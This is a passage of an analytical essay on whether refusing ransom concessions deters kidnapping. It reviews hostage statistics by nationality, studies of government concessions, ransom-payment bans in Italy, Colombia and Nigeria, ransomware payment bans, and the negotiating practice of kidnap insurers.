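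In September 1969, urban guerrillas in Brazil kidnapped the US ambassador. The US held that Brazil had a duty to protect foreign diplomats and should do whatever would free him. Brazil released 15 prisoners. Several other Latin American and Caribbean governments later made similar exchanges with tacit US approval. When guerrillas in Uruguay kidnapped Dan Mitrione, an American public safety adviser, in 1970, US officials urged Uruguay to negotiate and considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information. The guerrillas killed him ten days after kidnapping him.

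In March 1973, the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum, Sudan. Its demands included the release of Sirhan Sirhan, the assassin of Senator Robert Kennedy. When a reporter asked about the demands at a press conference, President Nixon said of giving in to blackmail, "we cannot do so and we will not do so." The hostage-takers heard his answer on the news and killed two Americans and a Belgian hours later. Nixon's answer became general US policy.

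The U.S. no-concessions policy was originally meant to stop host governments from leaving kidnappings for Washington to resolve. Deterrence later became the main justification, and more recently officials have stressed keeping money away from terrorist groups.

The policy also binds only the US government. Officials have generally let families, companies and other governments make concessions for American hostages. In 1985, hijackers who had forced an American airliner to land in Lebanon demanded that Israel free more than 700 prisoners. The United States promised only that it would not retaliate against Lebanon, but Israel freed some prisoners during the negotiations and 700 more afterwards. Even a kidnapper who fully understood US policy could therefore expect to gain something from an American hostage.

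### Early comparisons between countries

In the 1970s, Jenkins and his colleagues at RAND compared how governments had responded to urban guerrillas. Brazil gave in to rising demands, releasing 15 prisoners for the American ambassador, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. Uruguay refused to release anyone, but its guerrillas kept kidnapping, often for publicity. Argentina's government also refused, but companies there paid, so the guerrillas switched from officials to executives. Their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

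By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries. Jenkins attributes this mainly to the destruction of the guerrilla groups, often by brutal means, including torture and death squads. In Brazil, the guerrillas won every negotiation, but the police reportedly arrested 8,000 people around the time of the last one. The RAND researchers found no persuasive evidence that refusal had deterred kidnappers.

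The effect of refusal is hard to isolate when other things change at the same time. Embassy seizures, for example, became less common over the years. HSToday, a homeland security news site, notes that embassies had become virtual fortresses while governments were growing less willing to give in. The decline strengthened the belief that refusal deters hostage-takers, although better walls and guards alone might have caused it.

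These comparisons do show that kidnapping can be rare in a country where families pay ransoms. In the United States, families of people kidnapped by ordinary criminals routinely pay, often with help from the FBI. Kidnapping for ransom is still rare there because the police catch almost all the kidnappers and courts punish them severely.

Jenkins thinks there is better evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusing them deters it, though he admits to being on "soft ground". The two claims differ because someone else may pay after the government refuses, as companies did in Argentina.

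### Counting hostages by nationality

Later researchers had many more cases to compare. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), from the US think tank New America, listed 1,185 Westerners whom terrorist, militant and pirate groups had taken hostage since 2001. *Held Hostage* (Loertscher and Milton, 2015), a report from the US military academy at West Point, listed 1,485, counting citizens of every country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes Turkey. Jenkins used the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database, which goes back to 1970.

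| Nationality | Jenkins, 1970–2016 | Loertscher and Milton, 2001 to mid-2015 | New America, 2001–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 356 | 168 | 225 |
| United Kingdom | 149 | 149 | 137 |
| France | 143 | 136 | 143 |
| Italy | – | 154 | 148 |
| Germany | 108 | 123 | – |
| Turkey | – | 230 | – |

The American and British governments have the firmest policies against concessions, yet Americans come first in two of these counts of hostages and second in the other. New America found no clear link between a government's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage.

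But these totals are a poor measure of risk, because they don't account for how many people from each country were within the kidnappers' reach. Suppose 100,000 Americans and 20,000 French people work in dangerous places, and kidnappers take 50 Americans and 30 French people in a year. There are more American hostages, but each French worker's risk is three times as high (1.5 in 1,000 against 0.5 in 1,000). Loertscher and Milton explain that a proper comparison would require data on which foreigners were present in each area, and that such data are largely unavailable. They suggest that kidnappers took French people in 14 African countries partly because France's colonial history had left many of its citizens there.

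They also looked at trends, which depend less on how many people each country sends abroad. If jihadist groups had learned which governments pay, hostages from those countries should have become a growing share of the total. Jihadist kidnappings of Westerners did increase, from about 8 incidents a year in 2001–2009 to about 17 a year in 2010–2014. But kidnappings of French, Italian and German citizens did not clearly increase faster than those of other Westerners.

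This test could easily miss a moderate effect. Loertscher and Milton counted only 27 Italian and 34 German victims of jihadists in more than 14 years, and 16 of the Germans were tourists kidnapped in the Sahara in 2003. With so few victims, a single incident of that size can create or hide a trend.

Many kidnappers also seem not to know whom they are seizing. Gunmen who kidnapped an Argentine engineer in Nigeria in 2015 spoke little English, and when he said he was from South America, they thought he was American. On one account, the group that seized the tourists in the Sahara had stopped them to steal their vehicles. Loertscher and Milton conclude that nationality does not appear to influence whom kidnappers take, though it does appear to influence what happens to hostages afterwards.

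### What happens to hostages after capture

In March 2013, kidnappers in Syria seized two aid workers who were travelling together, Federico Motka and David Haines. The same group held both men in the same prison. It released Motka, who was Italian, in May 2014, and four months later it beheaded Haines, who was British.

Loertscher and Milton found similar differences across their whole list. The table shows percentages of hostages from each country.

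| Nationality | Released by jihadists | Killed by jihadists | Killed by other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 85 | 13 | 2 |
| Italy | 81 | 7 | 3 |
| France | 69 | just over 15 | 3 |
| Germany | 50 | 0 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 24 | 32 | 6 |
| United States | 16 or 18 | 47 | 15 |

(They give two figures for American releases. Turkey's high rate owes much to the Islamic State's release of 77 people in 2014. Without them, it would be about 57 percent.)

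New America's figures show the same pattern. Jihadist groups freed 81 percent of hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, 33 percent of British hostages and 25 percent of Americans. Americans made up about a fifth of the hostages on New America's list but 41 of the 90 murdered by their captors.

Refusing to pay may explain much of this gap, but probably not all of it. Jihadists were at war with the United States and Britain and sometimes wanted revenge or publicity more than money. The Islamic State's predecessors in Iraq killed seven captured American soldiers, whom they might never have ransomed. Leaving those seven out would lower the American rate from 18 of 38 to 11 of 31, or about 35 percent. Jihadists also carried out 73 percent of their killings within 30 days of capture, often before negotiations could have got far.

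But hostility alone does not explain the difference between the United States and France. Al-Qaeda's branch in North Africa regarded France as its main enemy, yet jihadist groups released most of their French hostages. Comparing hostages held by the same group also removes some other differences between the cases. New America reports that the Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria. The group murdered three of its four American hostages there, and the fourth died in captivity.

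France is another useful comparison because it moved towards a harder line in 2010. Twelve of the 16 French deaths on New America's list came after a failed raid that year. But at least five of these people died in rescue attempts or because their captors retaliated for raids, and France continued to pay some ransoms. The deaths are therefore better evidence about the danger of raids than about the effects of refusing to pay.

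These rates give a rough idea of the break-even ratio. Jihadists killed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of their other Western hostages, close to the relief fund's figures of 50 percent for refusing and 10 percent for paying. If ransom policy caused the whole difference, the loss per kidnapping would be 4.7 under refusal and 2.2 under payment, a ratio of 2.1. If hostility toward Americans caused half of the difference, the ratio would fall to about 1.3.

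Loertscher and Milton found that non-jihadist captors killed 15 percent of their American hostages and 3 percent of others. With those figures, the ratio would be only about 1.15. Paying saves fewer lives when most captors release their hostages anyway, so refusing to pay can be worthwhile even if it prevents fewer kidnappings.

### Following kidnappings over time

In 2012 David Cohen, a senior US Treasury official, said that kidnappers seemed to avoid Americans and Britons because they knew that those governments would not pay. Brandt and colleagues set out to test this. According to Jenkins's account of their study, they divided countries into three groups:

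- the United States and the United Kingdom;
- the European Union without the United Kingdom;
- ten countries that reportedly make concessions (Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland).

They counted how many citizens of each group terrorists kidnapped each month and used a Poisson model, a standard way to describe counts of rare events. If kidnappers strike at an average rate of λ times a month, the probability of exactly n kidnappings in a month is

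λⁿe^(−λ)/n!

If kidnappings average two a month, about 14 percent of months will have none and about 5 percent will have five or more, even if the underlying rate stays the same. One bad month after a ransom payment is therefore weak evidence that the payment led to more kidnapping.

The average rate can also change for reasons unrelated to ransoms, such as a war. A changepoint model accounts for this by letting the rate shift at dates that the researchers do not choose in advance. Suppose kidnappings jump from two a month to six when a civil war starts, and governments happen to pay several ransoms in the same year. In a model with one fixed average, the whole jump might look like an effect of the ransoms. A changepoint model can put a break at the start of the war and then estimate whether kidnappings rise further after the kidnappers' negotiating successes. The study is Bayesian, so it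 gives a range of plausible rates and dates, each with a probability.

| Group | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 | Estimated rise in the kidnapping rate from concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% | 87% (with the UK), mostly avoided |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% | 87% (with the US), mostly avoided |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% | 80% after 2006 |
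| Ten countries that make concessions | 20.2% | 23.8% | 72% after 2008 |

The 64 to 87 percent increase given earlier covers 2001–2013. For 1978–2013 as a whole, Brandt and colleagues estimated an increase of 26 to 57 percent. Two of the three researchers had reached a similar conclusion in 2009, finding that past concessions generated more future kidnappings than violent endings or deaths did.

On Jenkins's account, the 87 percent is an estimate of how many more Americans and Britons terrorists would have kidnapped if their own governments had made concessions. It is less direct than the estimates for the other two groups, because those kidnappings did not happen and so could not be observed. Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, a university press release, presents it instead as a comparison between countries that pay and countries that do not.

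The estimates of 80 and 72 percent are more direct, but they are not independent of each other, because eight of the ten countries in the last group are also in the second.

Following the same countries over time avoids the main problem with counting hostages by nationality. If there are always five times as many Americans as French people in dangerous places, this does not affect whether kidnappings of French people rise after France pays. But something else could still cause both the concessions and the later kidnappings. A terrorist group that is gradually gaining territory can seize more people and hold them long enough to get a large ransom. Researchers would see kidnappings rise after successful negotiations even if the money had no effect. A changepoint can account for a sudden shift, like the start of a war, but less easily for a group that grows stronger every month.

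The results also depend on which cases reach the database. Horner reports 84 American victims since 2001, far fewer than the 168 counted by Loertscher and Milton or the 225 counted by New America. Loertscher and Milton merged four existing databases and got 664 people, then found another 821 who were in none of them. If kidnappings that end in a ransom are more or less likely than others to reach the news, any estimate of the effect of paying could be wrong.

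### Negotiation rates in 125 countries

*Negotiating with terrorists* (Arin, Feess and Reich, 2011) used a third design, grouping hostage-takings by the country where they happened. Its data cover 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges in 125 countries and territories from 1978 to 2005. Someone negotiated with the terrorists in about a third of cases, and the terrorists got at least part of what they wanted in about a sixth.

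For each country and year, Arin and colleagues combined the number of attacks, deaths and hostages into an index:

E = log(1 + attacks + deaths + hostages)

They then estimated how E changed with the share of attacks that led to negotiations. They controlled for lasting differences between countries and for anything that affected the whole world in a given year. A bad year might cause more negotiation, so they predicted each year's negotiation rate from earlier data instead of using it directly.

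Hostage-taking increased with negotiation. The reported elasticity is 0.72, meaning that a 1 percent rise in the negotiation rate goes with a 0.72 percent rise in E. Because E is a logarithm, this does not mean 0.72 percent more hostage-taking. The underlying coefficient is 0.98. Taken at face value, it implies that the total inside the logarithm would grow by a factor of e^0.98, or about 2.7, if a country went from never negotiating to always negotiating.

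This is the closest thing in these studies to an estimate for a whole policy, and it is just above the relief fund's break-even ratio of 2.5. It is also very uncertain. The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.5 to 4.9, which is wide enough to be consistent with either paying or refusing. In the model, a bad year is usually followed by a better one, which lowers the lasting effect of the change to about 2.2. Because the total includes deaths and hostages as well as attacks, one hijacking with 200 passengers counts for far more than a dozen kidnappings.

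Arin and colleagues report a smaller elasticity, 0.37, for successful negotiations, and conclude that failed negotiations are even worse than successful ones. The smaller elasticity doesn't support this conclusion, since it mainly reflects that success was only half as common as negotiation. The underlying coefficients, 0.98 for negotiation and 1.04 for success, are almost equal. When they put both in the same model, success had no significant effect of its own, which suggests that willingness to negotiate may matter as much as paying. If so, an agent that refuses to pay but keeps talking to the kidnapper may lose some of the deterrent effect.

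They also checked whether terrorists who could not negotiate turned to bombings and other attacks instead, and found no evidence of it.

The monthly data were less consistent. After negotiation increased, hostage-taking rose in Iraq and Lebanon but fell in Colombia. After successful negotiations, it rose in Iraq and Colombia but fell in Lebanon. Each country had only about 40 negotiated cases in 28 years, and at most 12 successes, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

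### Why both kinds of study can be right

New America found no visible sign that refusing concessions protects a country's citizens, while Brandt and colleagues found that concessions lead to more kidnapping. Both findings would be true if kidnappers responded to the chance of getting a ransom for any foreigner and learned the hostage's nationality only after the kidnapping.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that taking a hostage costs a kidnapper 0.2 and a ransom is worth 1. If he cannot tell nationalities apart, kidnapping is profitable as long as more than 20% of foreigners come from countries that pay. If one country stops paying and that share falls from 80% to 70%, kidnapping is still profitable. That country's citizens are as likely to be taken hostage as before, and less likely to survive if they are. Each ransom the other countries pay also puts every country's citizens at risk,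 which is the same free-rider problem described earlier for relief funds.

Cohen's claim that kidnappers avoided Americans and Britons would then be wrong, even if he was right that ransoms encourage kidnapping. Todd Sandler, who co-wrote the 2016 study, told Horner that Americans would be the main target "no matter what we do", but that paying would make matters worse.

Secret payments can also hide a difference between countries. In 1971, guerrillas in Uruguay held the British ambassador for eight months and then let him go without getting any prisoners released. Officials regarded this as a success for the policy of refusing concessions. In 2002, a British newspaper reported that someone had secretly paid £42,000 for him, in a deal arranged by Salvador Allende, then Chile's president. A researcher who recorded this case before 2002 would have counted it as a successful refusal, even though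 the guerrillas knew that kidnapping Britain's ambassador had brought them money.

The more recent data probably have the same problem. Brandt and colleagues recorded concessions in only 23.8 percent of cases involving the ten countries that make them, yet jihadists freed 81 percent of hostages from European Union countries other than Britain. The two figures cover different kidnappers and slightly different countries, and captors sometimes release people without getting anything in return, but many of those releases probably involved payments that nobody reported.

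An AI agent's refusals might deter threats better than a government's do. A gunman on a road in Nigeria cannot check a stranger's passport before seizing him, but someone who wants money from the relief fund can find out how its agent responds to threats before choosing a victim. If he chooses the agent as his target first, the evidence that kidnappers ignore nationality tells us little about whether he would ignore the agent's policy. That evidence is more relevant if he seizes an aid worker by chance and only then looks for someone to pay.

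### From one concession to a whole policy

The relief fund needs to know how many more kidnappings it would face if it always paid than if it never did. Brandt and colleagues' estimates are based on governments that paid only some of the time, so it is misleading to compare them directly with the break-even ratio of 2.5, which applies to a fund that pays every ransom.

Suppose a fund would face 10 kidnappings a year if it always refused, and 72 percent more, or 17.2, if it behaved like the ten countries that make concessions. As before, each kidnapping causes a harm of 2 if the fund pays and 5 if it refuses, so always refusing causes a harm of 50 a year. The harm from sometimes paying depends on how often the fund actually pays.

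| Share of ransoms paid | Average harm per kidnapping | Annual harm | Extra kidnappings per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 4.28 | 74 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 60 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 2.9 | 50 | 0.6 |
| 81% | 2.57 | 44 | 0.5 |

If the countries paid for about 24 percent of their hostages, as recorded, a few payments caused a large increase in kidnapping, and always refusing would do much less harm than paying. If they secretly paid for most of their hostages, the same increase is spread over many payments, so each did less damage. If they paid for more than 70 percent, paying does less harm than refusing.

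Sandler put the result more simply to Horner, saying that a country that gives in to get one person back will have approximately one more taken, so "you're essentially trading one for one". The fund breaks even at 0.6 extra kidnappings per payment. Paying means a loss of 2 now and, if the fund refuses to pay in the later cases, a loss of 0.6 × 5 = 3 later. The total is 5, the same as the loss from refusing in the first place. At one extra kidnapping per payment, the total loss from paying is 7, so refusing is clearly better.

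## Laws that forbid paying ransom

The governments compared so far could change their minds each time someone took a hostage. A law against paying ransom takes the decision away from whoever receives the demand, much as a time lock takes the decision to open a safe away from a bank clerk. If refusing to pay deters kidnappers, kidnappings should become less frequent after such a law takes effect.

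A fall in kidnappings after a law bans ransom payments would be convincing evidence that the law deters kidnappers only if the law stopped people from paying, kidnappers knew this, and nothing else reduced kidnapping at the same time. Researchers would also have to check whether kidnappings rose among people the law does not cover, because kidnappers might have targeted them instead.

### Italy freezes families' assets

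Gangs kidnapped nearly 700 people for ransom in Italy between 1969 and early 1998. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, built a database of 654 kidnappings. They attribute 448 of them to Calabrian gangs that they presume belonged to the ’Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in Italy's far south. These gangs often seized business people or their children in the rich north and held them in the Calabrian mountains. The hostage died in 79 of the 654 cases.

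In March 1991, Italy's parliament made it compulsory to freeze the assets of a hostage and the hostage's close relatives, so that the family could not pay a ransom. The same law restricted kidnap insurance and let the Interior Ministry set up a joint unit of the country's rival police forces for each case.

*Relazione sui sequestri di persona a scopo di estorsione* (Mazzenzana, 2017) reprints yearly counts of kidnapping victims from a 1998 parliamentary inquiry, which recorded 12 victims in 1991.

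| Before the law | Victims | After the law | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 9 | 1992 | 7 |
| 1986 | 18 | 1993 | 9 |
| 1987 | 14 | 1994 | 5 |
| 1988 | 14 | 1995 | 2 |
| 1989 | 10 | 1996 | 1 |
| 1990 | 7 | 1997 | 4 |

The average fell from 12 victims a year to fewer than 5, but the largest fall came before the law. There were 75 victims in 1977 and an average of 49 a year from 1975 to 1984.

Extending the earlier trend gives an estimate of how many victims there would have been without the law, but the estimate depends on which year the trend starts. Between 1986 and 1990 the number of victims fell by about 21 percent a year, and if that had continued there would have been about 16 victims in 1992–1997. Measured from 1985, an unusually quiet year, the number fell by only 5 percent a year, which would have meant about 34 victims. The actual number was 28, so these figures show no clear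 effect of the law.

Barbieri and Mete also consider the law a weak explanation. Magistrates could already choose to freeze a family's assets, so the law made an existing practice compulsory. For example, kidnappers seized a young man named Cesare Casella in Pavia in January 1988. His family paid a billion lire that August, but the kidnappers demanded more. A magistrate then froze the relatives' bank accounts, more than a year before the law required it. Casella escaped in January 1990, after 743 days in captivity.

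#### Other reasons for the decline

Roberto Pennisi, an anti-mafia prosecutor in Calabria, told the inquiry that the 'Ndrangheta gave up kidnapping in 1991 because it had come to dominate the cocaine trade. A month of cocaine sales brought in far more than kidnapping did, and the cocaine trade was quieter and needed fewer people. The clans also made peace in 1991, ending a war that began in 1985. Their new leadership wanted to avoid attention, and every kidnapping brought police into the mountains.

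Many clans had moved into drugs well before 1991, which fits the early decline in kidnapping better than the law does. Barbieri and Mete accept that drugs mattered but give more weight to politics and policing. Casella's mother chained herself up in a Calabrian town square, and television coverage of cases like hers embarrassed a weak government. In January 1990, armed police at Luino, near the Swiss border, killed four men who were about to carry out a kidnapping. By then a few families did most of the kidnapping, which made them more skilled but easier for the police to identify. Arrests had already ended kidnapping by gangs of travelling fairground workers, who were active in the north between 1975 and 1983.

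The inquiry thought it might be more than a coincidence that the 'Ndrangheta withdrew in the same year as the law. Its best evidence comes from the six kidnappings in Calabria in 1992 and 1993. The kidnappers were young men from outside the 'Ndrangheta, and their victims were not rich. According to Pennisi, the kidnappers believed that if the family did not pay, somebody else would. Newspapers had reported that parts of the state had secretly paid earlier ransoms. The inquiry concluded that these kidnappings stopped when nobody except the families paid.

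This suggests that kidnappers respond to what they expect to be paid, although the evidence is a prosecutor's account of six cases. It also shows how a ban can fail even when kidnappers know about it, since the young men could accept that they would not get the family's money and still expect a ransom from the government.

#### Payment after 1991

Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that ransom payments continued. They found more evidence of payments in the 1990s than before, perhaps because officials had more trouble hiding secret funds from the press. They also think that the Interior Ministry kept its undercover contacts with the gangs and ended them only once the 'Ndrangheta was already giving up kidnapping. If so, the state stopped paying partly because kidnapping was ending, whereas a test of deterrence needs the payments to stop first.

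The best-known payment came after kidnappers seized Giuseppe Soffiantini, a businessman from near Brescia, in June 1997. They held him for 237 days and cut off part of both his ears. According to The Independent's *Hostage freed*, they collected five billion lire, half of what they were then demanding. Prosecutors had applied for permission to use money in "controlled" ransom payments, so the authorities could make exceptions to the freeze. According to a bill before the Senato della Repubblica in the late 1990s, the law did not properly balance the hostage's life against deterrence.

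A freeze can also change how kidnappers operate. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, studied 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 in which the hostage survived. After 1991 the cases split into two groups. Some ended within a few days, before the authorities could freeze anything. Others lasted about 200 days on average, perhaps because the family needed time to borrow from friends in secret.

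The statistics behind this are weak, because only about 17 of the 134 cases came after the law. In the main model, the law had no significant effect on how long a kidnapping lasted. When Detotto and colleagues allowed for a long-term trend towards longer kidnappings, a kidnapping under the new law was about three times as likely to end on any given day. In a separate model, the law had a significant effect on very short kidnappings, but the estimated size has 47 zeros after the decimal point, which usually means that a model has too many variables for its few cases.

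Very short kidnappings are also the easiest to hide from the police. A family that borrows money and gets its relative back in two days may never report the crime, and the law then lowers the official count without preventing the kidnapping. Underreporting is less likely to explain the fall in long kidnappings, since Barbieri and Mete say that victims' families reported almost all kidnappings.

The official count seems to miss some other victims too. Prosecutors in Milan told the inquiry about kidnappings within the city's Chinese community, including 12 in 1994. The national table lists only five victims for that year, so it must omit most of these. Adding all 12 would bring the total for 1994 to 17, the highest since 1986. The law did not deter these kidnappers, who were also Chinese and had no known link to the 'Ndrangheta. They were probably a new group, not the old one changing its targets.

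### Colombia's ten-month ban

Colombia went further than Italy by making it a crime to help pay a ransom. After about a million people signed a petition for a law against kidnapping, Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 40 de 1993* (1993) took effect that January. It set prison terms of 25 to 40 years for kidnappers, or up to 60 in the worst cases, and tried to block ransom payments in several ways.

- Anyone who helped to negotiate a ransom faced one to two years in prison.
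- Prosecutors would list the property of the hostage's family, who could go on using it but needed permission to sell it.
- Banks had to report unusual withdrawals by the family, and prosecutors had ten days to decide whether to allow them.
- Companies that helped to pay for an employee's release could lose their government contracts.
- Officials who helped would lose their jobs and could not hold public office for ten years.

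A citizen, Alberto Zuleta Londoño, challenged these provisions. He argued that the state had already failed to protect the hostage and should not stop people from protecting themselves. A presidential adviser defended the law, saying that in more than 60 percent of cases payment did not guarantee the hostage's life or safety.

The court sided with Zuleta that November. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia No. C-542/93* (1993) relies mainly on the defence of necessity, which excuses breaking the law to protect someone from a present danger. The defence applies if there is no other way to avoid the danger, the person did not cause it, and the law does not require them to face it. The court said that soldiers have a duty to face danger but hostages and their families do not. Because the duty to protect life comes from the constitution, an ordinary law could not remove this defence.

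The judges also rejected the argument that the general interest should come first. They held that a person is an end in himself, and that the state may not use him as a means to a general goal unless he freely agrees. Citizens have a constitutional duty to help people whose lives are in danger, and the court said this duty applies just as strongly to strangers. On this view, a relief fund that pays ransom for a villager it has never met is fulfilling that duty.

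The court called the claim that paying ransom harms society a "half-truth". It reasoned that the hostage might die now, whereas payment would cause harm only if the police failed to prevent further kidnappings. This is the weakest part of the ruling. If each payment leads on average to one more kidnapping, the later hostage is as real as the present one, even though nobody yet knows who it will be. The court could have accepted this and still held that the state may not sacrifice one person for another.

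The court kept the penalties for negotiators, officials and companies but exempted anyone acting out of necessity. Someone who handled a ransom for profit, or to enrich the kidnappers, could still go to prison. The court entirely struck down the controls on families' property and banks, but it upheld a ban on kidnap insurance. One group of dissenters held that no right, not even the right to life, is absolute.

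#### What the figures can show

The ban had clear start and end dates, and the court ended it for reasons unrelated to any change in kidnapping, so it would be a good test of a ban's effect if the figures were reliable. *Análisis de series de tiempo del secuestro en Colombia* (Rubio and Vaughan, 2021) reports that monthly kidnappings averaged 25 in the 1980s and 141 in the 1990s. Its data for 1992 to 1995 come from a single police source, so the 1993 figures can at least be compared with those for the years on either side.

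These figures include only reported kidnappings. Before the law passed, critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Colombians Hope Bill Will Take Kidnaping Trade Hostage* said that victims' families reported only 20 to 40 percent of kidnappings, and that several police officers had taken part in abductions. *Una verdad secuestrada* (2013), from Colombia's National Centre for Historical Memory (CNMH), says that nobody agrees on the totals.

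The ban could have made the reports less reliable, because a family that called the police risked losing control of its property. Suppose there were 100 kidnappings a month both before and after the ban. If families reported 30 a month before it and 20 after, kidnapping would seem to have fallen by a third. Congress tried to prevent this by making it a crime not to report a kidnapping and letting prosecutors relax the controls for families who cooperated, but it is unclear how many families trusted prosecutors to do so.

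Kidnappers could easily have known about such a public law, but they also had reason to doubt it would last. The legal challenge was before the court by June 1993, and a group able to hold someone for a year or more could wait for the ruling.

Kidnapping can change greatly for reasons other than ransom laws. According to InSight Crime's *Behind Colombia's Dramatic Fall in Kidnappings*, reported cases fell 92 percent, from 3,572 in 2000 to 282 in 2010, although families had been free to pay since 1993. Cases have since risen, from 160 in 2021 to 338 in 2023 and 406 in the first nine months of 2025, according to the European Union asylum agency's *Kidnapping*.

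### Nigeria's unenforced ban

In April 2022, Nigeria's Senate voted to punish anyone who paid a ransom with at least 15 years in prison. The BBC reported in 2024 that the ban had been in force since 2022 but the police had arrested nobody under it. Even a former government minister, Isa Pantami, publicly helped to raise the ransom for a group of sisters kidnapped in Abuja in January 2024.

SBM Intelligence, a Lagos consultancy that sells advice about such risks, publishes counts for each year from July to June.

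| Year | People kidnapped | Known ransom payments (millions of naira) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 3,420 | 654 |
| 2022–23 | 3,620 | 302 |
| 2023–24 | 7,568 | 1,050 |
| 2024–25 | 4,722 | 2,570 |

Known payments halved in the first year after the vote, but within two years they were higher than before it. Part of the later rise reflects inflation, since the naira lost more than two-thirds of its value against the dollar. Families may also have become more careful about admitting they had paid. The number of people kidnapped did not fall in the first year and doubled in the second.

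These figures miss most kidnappings. A household survey by Nigeria's statistics office estimated 2.2 million kidnappings in the year to April 2024, roughly 300 times SBM's count. That estimate may be far too high. The survey also found that about 65 percent of affected households had paid a ransom, so kidnappers who knew about the ban could see that it made little difference. Because most families paid, Nigeria's experience provides almost no evidence about whether refusing works.

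### Ransomware and public services

When criminals use ransomware to lock or steal an organisation's data, they often harm the people who depend on its services. In June 2024, an attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, forced the hospitals to postpone thousands of appointments. One of the hospitals later said that a delayed test result had contributed to a patient's death.

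In 2021, North Carolina banned its state agencies and local governments from paying ransomware attackers or even communicating with them. Florida banned payments by state agencies, counties and cities in 2022. Public bodies are easier to control than families, because auditors check their spending and their officials have little reason to break the law for someone else's data.

Attackers are also more likely to know about a ban than kidnappers are. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (Ryan, Fokker and colleagues, 2021), a study partly funded by the security company McAfee, describes how some criminals now choose large organisations and study them carefully. In 2019 they spent an average of 43 days unnoticed inside a victim's network, and used the company's accounts and business plans to decide how much to demand. Attackers who do this much research could easily find out that the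 target is a Florida county.

Ryan and colleagues adapt Selten's kidnapping game to this situation. The attacker demands R and the victim offers C. The attacker walks away with probability 1 − (C/R)^a, where a measures how aggressive he is. If he accepts the offer, his key recovers the data with probability β. A victim whose data is worth x does best to offer

C = aβx/(1 + a),

or the full demand if that is less. Suppose the data is worth 100, the key works 90 percent of the time and a = 1. The best offer is 45, so an attacker who knows all this asks for 45 and the victim pays.

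If the attack costs 5 to prepare, it is profitable when the chance of payment is above 5/45, or about 11 percent. A ban therefore deters attackers only if they believe that fewer than one in nine public bodies will find a way to pay. It will not deter criminals who attack thousands of computers without checking who owns them.

Attackers can also profit from a victim that refuses to pay, by selling its data or publishing it to frighten others. In 2024, a group called RansomHub attacked Florida's health department and published the stolen data after the department did not pay. Florida's ban on ransom payments seems to have stopped the payment, but it did not prevent the attack.

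Payment can also come from a contractor that the ban does not cover. PowerSchool, which stores student records for schools in North Carolina and elsewhere, paid extortionists after a breach in December 2024, though the North Carolina districts could not legally have done so. The following May, someone still used the stolen data to threaten school districts directly, including some in North Carolina.

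The UK plans a wider ban. In July 2025 the government said it would forbid ransom payments by public bodies, including hospitals, schools and local councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure such as energy and water. Other companies would have to tell the government before paying. The ban was not in the cybersecurity bill that ministers introduced that November. Because it would cover private as well as public operators of essential services, attackers would have fewer ways to keep threatening the same services through someone who can still pay.

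#### Fewer payments without fewer attacks

Far fewer victims pay than in the past, even where paying is legal. Coveware, a company that negotiates with attackers for victims, says 85 percent of its clients paid in early 2019 and 23 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Chainalysis, which sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024. Both companies profit from concern about ransomware, and Coveware's clients may differ from victims who never hire a negotiator. But neither company would obviously gain from reporting a false decline, and the two used different kinds of data.

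Attacks do not seem to have fallen along with payments. Chainalysis reported that criminals' websites named more victims in 2024 than in any earlier year. But those websites mostly list victims who have not paid, so the number can rise without any increase in attacks. For example, if criminals attack 1,000 organisations, about 400 names appear when 60 percent pay and about 750 when only 25 percent pay.

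Attackers may also respond to lower payment rates by attacking more organisations, at least for a time. A gang that needs ten ransoms a year to cover its costs must attack about 12 victims if 85 percent pay and 43 if 23 percent do. It gives up only when the extra attacks cost more than they bring in. A ban that reduces payments but leaves the extra attacks profitable could increase the number of victims.

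Italy's law is the best test so far, because it stayed in force and yearly counts exist from before and after it, but they show no clear break in 1991. The bans in North Carolina and Florida could provide a better test, since researchers can compare public bodies there with similar ones in other states during the same years. A new police method or a change in the criminal market would affect both groups, so a fall only where payment is illegal would be good evidence of deterrence. Researchers would need to count all attacks, including those that victims kept quiet, and check whether attacks on contractors and neighbouring states had increased.

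## Case studies of negotiated ransoms and prisoner exchanges

Most families and companies bargain over a ransom demand rather than refuse it or pay what the kidnapper first asks for. Kidnappers hear what others have collected, so how one family bargains affects what the next kidnapper expects.

Anja Shortland, an economist at King's College London, has studied the kidnap insurers at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market where about 20 competing firms write or reinsure all kidnap policies. At first these firms only refunded the ransom and left frightened relatives to negotiate. According to a review of Shortland's work in The New York Review of Books, people who overpay can become targets again. In 1983, for example, kidnappers freed the Hong Kong property developer Teddy Wang after his wife gave them $11 million. He was taken again in 1990, and this time she paid $60 million but never got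 him back. In the mid-1970s, insurers began to supply consultants to guide the negotiations, starting with the London firm Control Risks.

### How the insurers bargain

Shortland (2019), in *Held to ransom*, describes a method that has changed little since.

1. The employer buys the policy in secret. Employees do not know that they have cover, so they cannot reveal it to a kidnapper, and the policy usually becomes void if anyone confirms that it exists.
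2. After a kidnapping, the consultant checks that the caller really holds a living hostage.
3. A relative or a struggling subsidiary of the company does the talking, because kidnappers expect less from someone who looks poor. The consultant advises out of sight.
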